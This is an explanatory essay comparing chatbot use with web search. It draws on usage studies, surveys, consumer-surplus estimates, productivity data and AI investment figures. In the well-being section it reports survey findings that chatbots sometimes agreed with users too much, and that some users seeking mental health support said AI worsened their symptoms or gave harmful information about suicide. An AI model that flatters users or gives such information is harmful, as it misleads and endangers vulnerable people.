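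In September, OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) described new tasks becoming a regular part of how people use AI. The company followed about 6,200 workers from April to July. Tasks outside their occupation that they had already tried rose from 13.1% to 25.9% of their AI activity, according to the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press in *OpenAI最新研究* (2026).

That increase is partly automatic, because it depends on a running total, like OpenAI's count of the tasks that new users had ever tried. A better measure is whether someone who did a particular outside task one month did it again the next. People did so 23.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% for similar workers who hadn't done the task the month before. Most tasks weren't repeated the next month, but they could still have been worth doing. A small business, for example, may need a contract reviewed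 only once a year.

People who ask for help with tasks outside their own job seem, from their prompts, to want the problem handled rather than to learn the other job. Their requests for these tasks were on average 20 characters shorter than those for their own work and more often included examples and background. OpenAI's researchers describe this as borrowing expertise, where users explain the situation and ask the model to deal with it. Users were also slightly more likely to ask the model to check the result on these tasks.

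Some of these users are doing work they would once have hired a freelancer to do. In November, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier: AI’s effect on freelance work* (2026), a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work. If replacing freelancers were the main effect of chatbots, demand should be falling across the board. The study also found that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours, but this doesn't show that AI made the projects bigger, because clients with big projects may be more likely to ask for AI.

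### Agents and how much supervision they need

The consultants in the BCG experiment guided the model through every step, but a user can hand a job to an agent and come back to the result. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active users of OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. The hours are estimates of the size of the tasks people requested, and they don't show how often Codex succeeded.

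Two cases from 2026 give a better idea of what agents can finish. The first is the conversion of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, described how Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

Supervising can't have meant reading every line, because the original alone would take more than 18 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day. Software can do much of the checking in such a conversion. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a working program, rejects many common memory errors, and engineers can run the same tests on the old and new versions to see whether they behave alike. The engineer still has to decide what to test, notice when the agents are going wrong and judge when the program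 is ready, and someone who couldn't code could hardly do that.

A search engine could have found guides to converting Zig into Rust, but not the converted program. A team of programmers could have written it, probably over many months. So AI saved time if Bun's developers would have switched anyway, and made the switch possible if the cost would otherwise have kept them on Zig. Sumner's account isn't independent evidence, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, but users can judge for themselves whether the new program works.

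The second case is a project by Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. A proof can cover every possible input within stated limits, while testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. A separate program can check each step of the proof. In some libraries, Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false.

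Experts have been able to write such proofs for decades, but doing so was usually too expensive. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. That figure isn't directly comparable with the work behind any one of the new proofs, because the seL4 team proved that the code does what its specification requires, which is much more than proving that it can't fail in a particular way. One of the new proofs, for example, shows that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on a particular type of chip, for any input up to a set size. Still, probably nobody would have paid experts to do this for 123 libraries, so most of the proofs probably reflect a new capability.

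Proofs need a different kind of supervision from the Bun conversion. Nobody has to read the steps, because the checking program will reject a proof with a gap. Anthropic's commercial interest is also less of a concern here than in its staff survey, since an outsider can run the checker. But people have to check that the property is worth proving and that the formal statement means what they think it does. In the example above, they would need to know that the result covers only programs that do one thing at a time, and decide whether the limit on input size is high enough for their use of the library.

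## Conversation, role-play and emotional support

The woman who couldn't sleep for worry about her father didn't ask a question in her first message. Suppose the chatbot replies that this sounds frightening and asks how he is doing. She writes that he started a new blood-pressure drug on Monday and has felt dizzy since. Two messages later, she asks whether dizziness is a common side effect.

Her first message is expressive use, while her last is close to a lookup, since any page about the drug would list its side effects. But the model has her earlier messages, so its answer can take into account when he started the drug and how worried she is. On a search engine, she would probably have typed only the drug's name and "dizziness".

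A chatbot's sympathetic tone comes from training. The text it learns from includes many kind replies to emotional messages, and developers then steer the model toward replies that people rate highly. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT built classifiers to detect emotional behavior by both users and the chatbot. They found personal questions in far more conversations than pet names such as "honey".

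The "Expressing" conversations in the four-country study were mostly mixed like this one. One user in India described a long-distance relationship at length, then asked whether the age gap would be acceptable there. A user in Brazil pasted a verse of scripture and asked what it meant, but also described a religious role they were preparing for and a health condition that made it difficult. A search engine could have explained the verse, but not how it applied to that user's situation.

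In role-play, the user sets a scene and plays one character while the model plays another. On Character.AI, people create characters for others to talk to. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found that most of the characters it examined were intimate or hinted at intimacy. Only 5% of the popular ones had descriptions of a non-intimate relationship. One of these, an awkward but happy family, had more than 35 million interactions. Some users also wrote that they acted out situations that had previously triggered mental health episodes, so role-play and emotional support overlap. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that role-play made up 43.3% of companion-like use in donated ChatGPT histories, and mental health made up 24.3%.

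### Three years of chat histories

The best evidence on how this use has grown comes from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, who paid 1,252 people to upload their complete ChatGPT histories. The 202,590 conversations run from December 2022 to February 2026. Personal use made up 55.0% of conversations in Nigeria, 55.4% in Pakistan, 61.5% in India and 63.7% in Brazil. Work and coursework each made up about a fifth of conversations overall.

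Over the three years, the share of conversations that sought information fell only modestly, and the share that delegated a task did not grow. The share labeled Expressing rose from a few percent to about a fifth or more in every country.

The rise also occurred among long-term users, so new users don't explain it. The researchers compared the first three active months of 449 long-term users with their last three, typically 20 months later. The Expressing share of their conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points on average and increased for 81% of them. The Asking share fell by 10.6 points and the Doing share by 3.0. Bing Copilot users changed much less in 2024, but the researchers followed them for only a few months.

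The growth is harder to interpret because about two-thirds of the classifier's Expressing labels were wrong. If that holds for recent conversations, the number of wrong labels must have grown too, since the early months had only a few Expressing labels in total per 100 conversations. Many of the wrong labels were on requests that included personal details, so much of the measured growth probably comes from people including more of these details in their requests, rather than chatting more for its own sake.

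Users may have learned that giving more detail gets them a better answer, or newer models may lead them to share more. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella can't tell these explanations apart.

The totals also describe only the study's participants, not their countries as a whole. The researchers recruited them through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online jobs. Two-thirds were men, the median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil, and many were students. Few had salaried office jobs, which probably lowers the share of chatbot use that was for work.

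People with the most intimate chat histories may also have refused to take part, which would make emotional use look rarer than it is. Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI-Wrapped* that people may hesitate to share their chats for fear of being judged, even when researchers remove personal details and keep no raw data. The comparison of each person's early and late months is less vulnerable to these problems, but it covers only people who kept using ChatGPT for at least a year.

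### How therapy can rank first with 4%

Estimates of emotional use seem to contradict each other. In 2025 Marc Zao-Sanders, who runs a consulting and technology company, published a ranking of AI uses in Harvard Business Review. Therapy and companionship came first, up from second the year before, while "specific search" fell from third to 13th, according to *How people are really using Gen AI now* (2025). In OpenAI's count that year, only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% were for games and role-play, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University.

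The gap is much smaller than it looks. Zao-Sanders (2025) explains in *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI* that therapy and companionship made up only about 4% of his data. That was enough to rank first because he used well over 100 categories, which averaged less than 1% each. The ranking depends on how he divided the use cases. About 20% of them concerned learning and education, which would easily have come first as a single category.

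His data also measure what people write about chatbots, which is different from what they use them for. *Artificial Intimacy* (2025) describes how he collected Reddit and Quora posts, along with articles, over 12 months. People are more likely to write about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that converted ounces to grams.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) shows how this selection works. The study covers 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, from December 2022 to November 2025. Posts about programming became less common, probably because programming with ChatGPT was no longer news and programmers had moved to specialized forums. Comparisons with Google search also became less common. Posts about therapy and about attachment to ChatGPT began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a more conversational model, in May 2024.

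Over the three years, 4,815 posts (3.5% of the total) were about therapy or companionship, a share close to Zao-Sanders's figure. Of these, 2,253 were about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, with 364 about both. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 406 of 1,332 complaints (30.5%) involved emotional use. Forum posts are therefore good evidence of which uses people feel strongly about, but not of how common those uses are.

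Harvard Business Review's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (2026) uses a larger dataset than the previous ranking and adds LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube as sources. Therapy and companionship still rank first among its 12,637 use cases. The new sources have the same bias toward uses that people think are worth telling others about.

The share is also low when measured by conversations. In 2025 Anthropic classified 131,484 of 4.5 million Claude conversations, or 2.9%, as affective, according to *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026). This category included coaching and advice about other people as well as counseling and companionship. Someone who asks how to handle a difficult boss is seeking advice, so the share of purely expressive conversations must be lower.

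Counting users gives much higher figures. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Of those who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% said they used them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, 25% for deep conversation and 14% for role-play.

| What the researchers counted | Closest measure of emotional use | Share |
|---|---|---|
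| ChatGPT messages (OpenAI) | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Claude conversations (Anthropic) | Support, advice, coaching and companionship | 2.9% |
| Posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum (Dai and colleagues) | Therapy or companionship | 3.5% |
| Posts and articles (Zao-Sanders) | Therapy and companionship | about 4% |
| Weekly chatbot users in the UK (Enock and Margetts) | Personal and emotional support, at least occasionally | 31% |

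The first and last rows can both be right. Suppose 100 people each send 100 messages a month, and 31 of them each send six about personal troubles. That is 186 messages out of 10,000, or 1.9%, even though nearly a third of the users sent some. The same 1.9% could come from two people who write about little else. We can't tell which from the share of messages alone, and the difference matters if the risk is that a few people become dependent.

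OpenAI's 1.9% figure also leaves out some emotional use. Its classifier gives each message one topic, so a question from someone frightened about their father's dizziness would probably be labeled as health.

Bodner and colleagues found survey estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users, with a weighted average of about 27%. Surveys that verified respondents' identities averaged 19%, compared with 35.8% for the others. The surveys also covered very different groups, including one sample of Americans with mental health conditions, so the overall average doesn't describe any real population.

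Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend as much on the survey's definition as on its sample. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classifies 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users", a group that includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement in the previous six months. Only 20% of that group, or about 5% of adult internet users (0.27 × 0.20), had turned to a chatbot when they felt lonely.

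### Effects on well-being

Many people say these conversations help. In the Elon survey, 77% of the group said they often or sometimes felt better after using AI, and 16% said they felt worse. The survey also found that 35% said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, which may feel pleasant at the time. It covered recent users, so it would have missed people who felt worse and stopped using AI.

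Bodner and colleagues also describe a UK survey with more worrying results. Of the people who used AI for mental health support, 11% said it had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, 9% said it had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide. These people were already looking for support, so some might have got worse anyway, but giving them harmful information about suicide is a failure whatever happened afterward.

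Phang and colleagues tried to go beyond such reports in two ways. First, they ran classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, comparing very heavy users of its voice feature with randomly chosen voice users. Most of these users talked to ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. In a survey of 4,076 users from the two groups, only a minority of each group considered ChatGPT a friend.

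They also ran a randomized trial in which 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days, some by text and some by voice. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Participants had about 32 conversations each, or just over one a day.

People who used ChatGPT by voice had better outcomes than people who used text, once the researchers adjusted for time spent using it. Those who used it for longer had worse outcomes, as did those who were lonelier at the start.

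The result about time is weaker evidence because the researchers randomly assigned people to a version of ChatGPT but let them decide how long to talk to it. A bad month may lead someone to talk for longer. Adjusting for time also complicates the result for voice. If speaking makes people stay longer, and staying longer does harm, comparing people who spent equal time hides part of the effect of voice. Since everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, it can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

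*Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained use of AI companions predicted lower well-being, and that less contact with other people accounted for the link. Chatbots may be crowding out friends, but losing touch with friends could also lead someone to an AI companion, and the finding doesn't settle which came first.

The evidence is mixed. A short conversation may comfort someone on a bad night, while months of heavy use may be associated with isolation. A better test would randomly assign lonely people to a chatbot, to written advice like that found through a search, or to no new help, and follow them for a year.

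### What this use does to the search-engine claim

People didn't use Google for role-play or company. Even the lowest count of these uses, 1.9% of messages, is enough to refute the claim that people use chatbots *only* as search engines. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is about 48 million messages.

That share is too small to disprove the claim that people mostly look things up. The mixed conversations are stronger evidence against it. When someone describes their symptoms and fears and then asks about a medicine, the wide definition of search-like use may well include the message, even though a search engine could have supplied only part of the answer. The wide estimate of about half of ChatGPT messages is therefore probably too high.

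None of this shows that people get much value from using chatbots this way. In the Elon survey, 24% said they would greatly miss talking to AI about personal matters, but 36% said they wouldn't miss it at all. OpenAI may profit either way, possibly in ways that harm users. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) suggests that the shift toward personal use could help the company's advertising business, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that people tell chatbots the things advertisers most want to know.

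In the Elon survey, 39% agreed that AI "understands me better than most people", but this reflects how the replies made them feel and doesn't show that AI is intelligent. One respondent compared the relationship to a friendship in some ways, but thought that AI doesn't care about its users and is "good at making me feel like it does".

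## How to value what chatbots add to search

Someone who gets a chatbot usually has a search engine already. To find out what the chatbot is worth to her, we need to compare having both tools with having search alone:

value added = value of having both tools − value of having search alone

Suppose a user brings a chatbot 100 tasks a month, and each would take ten minutes longer without a chatbot or search engine. She values her time at $12 an hour, or 20 cents a minute. A search engine would have handled 60 of the tasks nearly as well, so the chatbot saves only one minute more than search on each. Search would have been no help with the other 40.

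| Comparison | Minutes saved a month | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot against no tool | 100 × 10 = 1,000 | $200 |
| Both tools against search alone | (60 × 1) + (40 × 10) = 460 | $92 |

Search would have provided more than half of the $200 in value anyway. If search could have handled 90 of the tasks, the chatbot would add only $38. But if the remaining ten tasks were programs that each saved her an hour, the chatbot would add $138, even though nine in ten of her requests were close to lookups.

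A chatbot's value depends on more than the time it saves. When someone uses it for a task they would otherwise have left undone, the gain is what the result is worth to them, minus the value of the time they spend on it. Mistakes reduce the chatbot's value. In the car-buying experiment, people using GPT-3.5 would have made about one extra mistake for every 26 minutes saved. At $12 an hour, 26 minutes is worth $5.20, so the tool was worth using only if the average mistake cost less than that.

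### What people would accept to give something up

We rarely know how many minutes people save, so economists often ask about value directly. They want to measure consumer surplus, which is what a good is worth to its users beyond what they pay. They can't infer this from the price of a free service, but they can estimate it by offering users money to stop using the service.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, offered each person a single amount of money to give up a service, and varied the amount between people. The share who refuse at each amount shows how value is spread across users. For Facebook, the researchers carried out the choices of one person in every 200, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. Selected people who had agreed to leave received the money after staying off the site for a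 month. The median user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016, and $38 in 2017.

In response to a hypothetical question in 2017, the median American wanted $17,530 to give up all search engines for a year. Email came next at $8,414, then maps at $3,648. The figures may be high partly because many people need these services for their jobs.

The same study also found a much lower value for search by asking people to choose the best and worst from lists of possible losses. Losing search engines for a year ranked as worse than earning $500 less, but not as bad as earning $1,000 less. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to keep it, and the ranking exercise is closer to asking what they would pay. Search ranked above email and maps with both methods, so the order is more reliable than the $17,530 figure.

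### Estimates for generative AI

Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States was $97 billion in 2024. They published the estimate in a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Slides by Collis show the calculation as 82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12 months.

For the newer estimates in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month in return for one of seven amounts, from $1 to $500.

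| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The $97 billion and $116 billion estimates both use an average value of $98 per user, so the whole difference comes from the number of users. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the total had reached $183 billion by July 2026. All of the increase since March came from new users, because the average value per user fell slightly.

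This survey question comes close to measuring what chatbots add to search. Someone who gives up ChatGPT and its competitors can still use Google, so the answer is roughly the value of having both tools minus the value of search alone. It is only approximate because respondents may not have considered whether they would also lose the AI answers in Google's results.

The $172 billion total depends heavily on a small number of people. Half of users would have given up every AI tool for a month for about $11. If everyone had valued the tools at that median, the total would have been about $16 billion. The average is the right figure for a total, but about 12% of people refused even $500. Counting each of them at $500 contributes $60 of the $124.50 average. If equal numbers of people saw each of the seven offers, that $60 comes from only about 33 refusals.

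Nobody was going to pay these people, so they lost no money by refusing. But some, such as a programmer who would struggle to do her job without AI, may really have wanted far more than $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore think the cap may make their total too low. They are more confident in the change over time, because any bias from hypothetical questions should be similar in each survey.

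### Why the two figures can't be compared or added

The median for generative AI comes to $138 a year ($11.48 × 12), while the median for search engines was $17,530. This doesn't mean chatbots are worth less than 1% as much as search, because the search question was about losing every search engine when people had no chatbot to use instead, while the AI question is about losing chatbots but keeping search.

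How long people go without a service also matters. In the Facebook experiment, people wanted 2.7 times as much money to give it up for two weeks as for one, so multiplying a monthly figure by 12 probably understates what they would want for giving up AI for a year. Using the average for AI instead of the median doesn't solve the problem, because we would then be comparing an average with a median.

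Adding the separate values of two tools can overstate their combined value when they do some of the same work. For example, search alone might be worth $100 a month to someone, a chatbot alone $90, and the two together $120.

- Adding the values of each tool alone gives $190, which counts the shared work twice.
- Asking what she would want for losing each tool while keeping the other gives $20 for the chatbot and $30 for search. The sum is $50, which leaves out most of the shared work.
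- Adding the value of search alone to what the chatbot adds gives the right answer, $100 + $20.

The 2017 search survey and the 2026 AI survey both used questions of this last kind, but with different people, nine years apart, and about different lengths of time. Medians from separate groups also don't add up to the median for both tools together, so adding $17,530 and $138 doesn't give a useful figure.

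### Thirty minutes a week at home

Iscenko and colleagues at Google estimate the value of time instead. They write that if AI saved Americans an average of 30 minutes a week on household work, the savings could be worth about $100 billion a year. They count only work you could pay someone else to do, such as cooking, cleaning, shopping and childcare, which takes the average American 17.8 hours a week. They value each hour at $12.02, a rate the US Bureau of Economic Analysis uses for the cost of hiring someone to do the work.

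The calculation can be reconstructed in three steps:

1. Thirty minutes a week is 26 hours a year.
2. At $12.02 an hour, that is worth about $313 per person.
3. The study's other totals imply about 268 million adults, which gives $84 billion.

To reach $100 billion, people would have to save about 36 minutes a week, so Google's figure is rounded up generously.

The bigger problem is that the 30 minutes is an assumption. ATLAS records conversations and has no data on how long anyone spent cooking or shopping. In their fuller calculation, Iscenko and colleagues assume AI saves between 0.5% and 5% of household time, which gives estimates from $15 billion to $149 billion.

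The 30 minutes is also an average over all adults, including those who never use AI. If 56% of them use it, as in the survey behind the consumer surplus estimate, users would have to save about 54 minutes each on average. That is possible for someone planning a move or comparing insurance, but chatbots can't do physical chores such as laundry. Iscenko and colleagues cite one study that found time savings of 43 to 64% on some online household tasks, such as browsing for shopping, but these are only a small part of housework.

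The estimate also doesn't account for what people would have used instead. If a search engine could have saved 20 of the 30 minutes, the chatbot saves only ten more, worth about $28 billion. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out leisure and better decisions, and $12.02 is a low price for an hour of help with taxes.

Iscenko and colleagues note that their range is not completely out of line with the $172 billion consumer surplus. This is weak support for their range, because the surplus also covers work and leisure, and a range this wide would fit many totals. The two figures also cover some of the same value, so we shouldn't add them.

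### Time saved at work

For paid work, we can use survey answers instead of an assumption. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask American workers how many extra hours they would have needed last week to do the same work without generative AI. They would still have had search engines, so this is the right comparison. In the second quarter of 2026, the answers implied that AI saved 2.17% of all work hours, up from 1.41% in late 2024.

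According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for their jobs in the previous week. If they worked typical hours, the average user saved about 5.5% of their work time, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. Workers used AI during 6.3% of all work hours. Without it, the same work would have taken about 8.5% of all work hours, so AI cut the time spent on that work by roughly a quarter.

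These figures rely on people's own estimates, and the programmers in METR's study believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The survey also uses only broad ranges, from less than one extra hour to more than four.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) update their Danish study, which uses payroll records and so doesn't depend on anyone's memory. It found that chatbots had essentially no effect on earnings or hours, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for people whose employers had invested in chatbots.

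Chatbots had still changed people's work. About 85% of users said they put the time they saved into other tasks. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of the users who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. These users were too few to noticeably change average earnings. Ambitious people may also be more likely both to try a chatbot and to look for a better job.

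The economist Jason Furman sees signs that AI is raising productivity in the US economy as a whole, but calls them "debatable and not large" (Furman, 2026, *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*). Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues are a little more skeptical (2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). They also find small effects so far, and think the recent rise in productivity growth mostly reflects causes that came before generative AI. They note that most firms use AI very little or not at all.

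### How all three findings can be true

Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week and a chatbot saves her 3% of her time, the average that Danish users reported. If she spends that time on other useful work, her employer gains about $30 a week. If the employer passes on a quarter of that gain as higher pay, her earnings rise by 0.75%, which is too little for the Danish study to have distinguished from no effect. Her hours wouldn't change, because she spends the saved time working.

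The time savings in the American survey are also too small to show up clearly in national productivity. The share of hours saved rose by about three-quarters of a percentage point in 18 months. Even if people had worked as productively in the saved hours as in any others, this would have added only about half a point a year to productivity growth, which can easily vary by that much for other reasons. If they had spent half the saved time on longer breaks or on checking AI output, the effect would have been about a quarter of a point a year.

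Economists also disagree about which measure of productivity to trust. Fortune (2026) reports that US labor productivity, or output per hour of work, has grown solidly, while total factor productivity has hardly grown since a surge after the pandemic. Total factor productivity measures how efficiently the economy turns all its inputs, including equipment, into output. Output per hour can rise simply because workers have more equipment, so its growth alone doesn't show that AI has made the economy more efficient.

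Free use at home is mostly missing from all these figures. *The Progression of "Free" Digital Content to AI*, a working paper, treats free media and AI as something people get in exchange for viewing advertisements or supplying marketing information. Counting free content this way would have added 0.22 percentage points a year to US growth between 2022 and 2025, compared with 0.09 points between 1995 and 2022. These estimates cover all free content, so we can't credit the whole increase to chatbots.

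### Can a better search engine pay for the data centers?

Investors' version of the claim is that a better search engine could never earn enough to justify what companies are spending on AI. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which for the first time is more than the cash these companies' operations bring in.

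About two-thirds of the cost of an AI data center is computing equipment, and the rest is buildings and power supply. Suppose the equipment lasts five years, the rest lasts 20, and investors want a 10% annual return. An investment of $800 billion would then have to earn about $200 billion a year:

- $107 billion to replace the equipment ($533 billion ÷ 5)
- $13 billion to replace the buildings and power supply ($267 billion ÷ 20)
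- $80 billion for investors

That figure excludes electricity and staff, and another year of spending at the same rate would require the same amount again. Google's search advertising brought in about $198 billion worldwide in 2024, according to Alphabet's annual report, so even a chatbot that took all that revenue would barely cover one year's investment.

AI companies were earning far less than that in 2024. Collis puts US revenue from generative AI at about $7 billion that year. For 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a mid-year forecast of $14.2 billion in consumer revenue worldwide. Carollo and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown extremely fast since then, so neither figure is a good guide to late 2026. Neither figure separates revenue by source, but rough calculations show how much each source might bring in.

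| Source of revenue | Assumptions | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | 1 billion users, of whom 5% pay $20 a month | $12 billion |
| Advertising | A fifth of Google's search volume, earning as much per search | $40 billion |
| Business use, including coding | US employers pay a fifth of the value of the time saved | $47 billion |

The last row starts from the 2.17% of work hours saved. At the average salary of $68,354 in Google's study, that is worth about $1,480 a year per worker, or roughly $237 billion for 160 million workers. The total would be higher if it included employers elsewhere and agents that do work nobody had time for.

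The three rows total about $99 billion, or half of what one year's investment would need to earn. On these assumptions, search-like use can't pay for the spending, and neither can today's business use in the United States alone. In August, ING (2026) also described direct consumer spending on AI subscriptions as limited.

A chatbot could still be more than a better search engine, because companies can charge much more for some kinds of work than for searches. If a programmer costs her employer $150,000 a year and an AI tool makes her 10% more productive, the tool is worth $15,000 a year. That is more than 60 times the $240 a year that a $20 monthly subscription costs. Investors are betting that this kind of use will grow, and they could be right even if most requests are still lookups.

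The investors also assume that all the spending is for chatbots, but the same companies rent out computers for other purposes and use AI to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Furman estimates that US spending on data centers and their equipment is about 2.5% of GDP, of which 1.3 percentage points are above the earlier trend, so roughly half of the spending might have happened without the AI boom.

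Investors could lose money on a very useful technology. The 2019 consumer surplus study cites an estimate that producers keep only 2.2% of the total benefit from new technology, because competition lowers prices and customers get the rest. If AI produced $1 trillion a year in benefits and its makers kept that share, they would earn $22 billion. Chatbots could therefore add a lot to search even if profits are disappointing, and high share prices are poor evidence that they do.

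### Why revenue, value and use rank differently

The most common use of a chatbot may not be the most profitable, and the most profitable may not be the most valuable. Here is one person's month, with invented figures:

| Use | Times a month | Revenue for the AI company | Value added to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts | 60 | $0 | $6 |
| Choosing hotels | 8 | $4, from advertisers | $3 |
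| Fixing an employer's software | 5 | $30, from the employer | $50 |
| Understanding a diagnosis | 2 | $0 | $80 |

Looking up facts comes first by use, software by revenue and the diagnosis by value.

Revenue depends on whether somebody will pay. Nobody will pay much for a fact that Google gives away, but a hotel will pay to advertise to someone about to book a room. That ad may do little for society if it only takes a booking from another hotel. Employers pay for software because they can sell it or save money with it. A frightened patient might value a clear explanation more than the hotel values its ad or the employer its software, but she can get one from a free chatbot, so revenue may not reflect its value to her.

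People can use chatbots heavily for learning without AI companies earning much from it. In 2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 260 million learning-related messages a day, according to David Deming's newsletter, forklightning. Many students have little money, and much of the benefit of learning may come years later, when no AI company can charge for it.

Social value also includes effects on people who aren't using the chatbot. If a website closes because chatbots answer its readers' questions, its owner loses income and other people lose a source. The consumer surplus estimates leave out these losses, along with any harm that users don't notice.

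Lookups seem to add value too, not just production. In the March 2026 survey, people who used AI to seek information wanted more money to give it up than otherwise similar people who didn't use it that way. The same was true of practical guidance, technical help and self-expression, but not of writing or making images. Deming has described Expressing messages as having "little or no economic content". That may be true of the market economy, but it doesn't fit the amounts these users said they would accept to give up AI.

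The survey compared people, not individual requests, so its results don't show how much a single lookup is worth. Someone who ticked "writing" may have valued the writing highly but had a good alternative, such as doing it herself. The strongest predictor of how much people valued AI was how often they used it. Regular users' median value was about $37 a month higher than infrequent users', whatever they used it for.

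## What patterns of use say about intelligence

Usage records don't establish the claim about intelligence, that chatbots only find and reword what people have already written. Many requests are lookups, but that doesn't imply that the system can only look things up. Nor does a system's ability to do remarkable things imply that people use it for them. To learn what a model can do, we have to look at how it produces answers and at what it has produced when somebody asked for something hard.

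### Use as a measure of ability

In the Harvard Gazette's *The fear*, David Deming called the findings of the 2025 ChatGPT study "more wholesome and practical than I expected". He said they were "probably a disappointment if you think this thing is taking over the world" and didn't make a good story for people who predict huge productivity gains.

This is fair as a remark about use. In mid-2025, people were using ChatGPT for a lot of homework and recipes, not handing their jobs over to it. Deming called information seeking "basically the same thing as Google search", but he also said that ChatGPT can do things a web search can't, such as adapt a set of stretches to a 65-year-old with a hurt hamstring and then change them when he objects.

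It would be a mistake to conclude from the same figures that the system isn't very capable. If shares of use measured ability, the fall in Technical Help from 13.5% to 4.6% of messages between July 2024 and September 2026 would mean that ChatGPT had become much worse at technical work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes what AI could do over roughly the same period. In July 2024, systems built specially for mathematics reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude released a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, long the most famous open problem in the subject.

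What people ask for also depends on demand, habit and access. Few people need an unsolved conjecture settled. If 1,000 mathematicians each sent ChatGPT 100 messages a day about open problems, their messages would be one in 25,000 of the 2.5 billion sent daily. OpenAI's monthly sample of a million would contain about 40 of them, and the company withholds any cell with 100 or fewer. The published statistics could therefore omit the most advanced use of the system.

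Use depends partly on habit, since people who have typed short questions into a search box for twenty years will probably keep doing so. It also depends on access. OpenAI's best-known proofs came from models the public couldn't use because OpenAI hadn't released them.

We also can't infer how people use a model from what it can do. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. They came from about 4,000 problems that the company itself had given to its model, so we can't learn from them how its customers use chatbots.

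### Three arguments that models retrieve

The best-known argument that models only retrieve is the writer Ted Chiang's *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). It begins with a Xerox photocopier that saved space by storing similar-looking parts of an image only once. When it copied a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters, the copy was sharp but labeled all three rooms 14.13. Chiang argues that ChatGPT does something similar to the web. It keeps the gist of the text and fills the gaps by interpolation, estimating what is missing from what lies on either side. He compares the facts it invents to the wrong labels on the floor plan. He also argues that ChatGPT seems to understand the text because it rewords it, and we associate word-for-word repetition with students who haven't learned anything.

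Chiang took seriously the idea that very good compression might require understanding. The most compact way to store a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. But GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, hadn't worked out those rules. It almost always added two-digit numbers correctly but got only 10% of five-digit sums right, apparently because it didn't carry the 1. Without carrying, 478 + 356 comes to 724 instead of 834.

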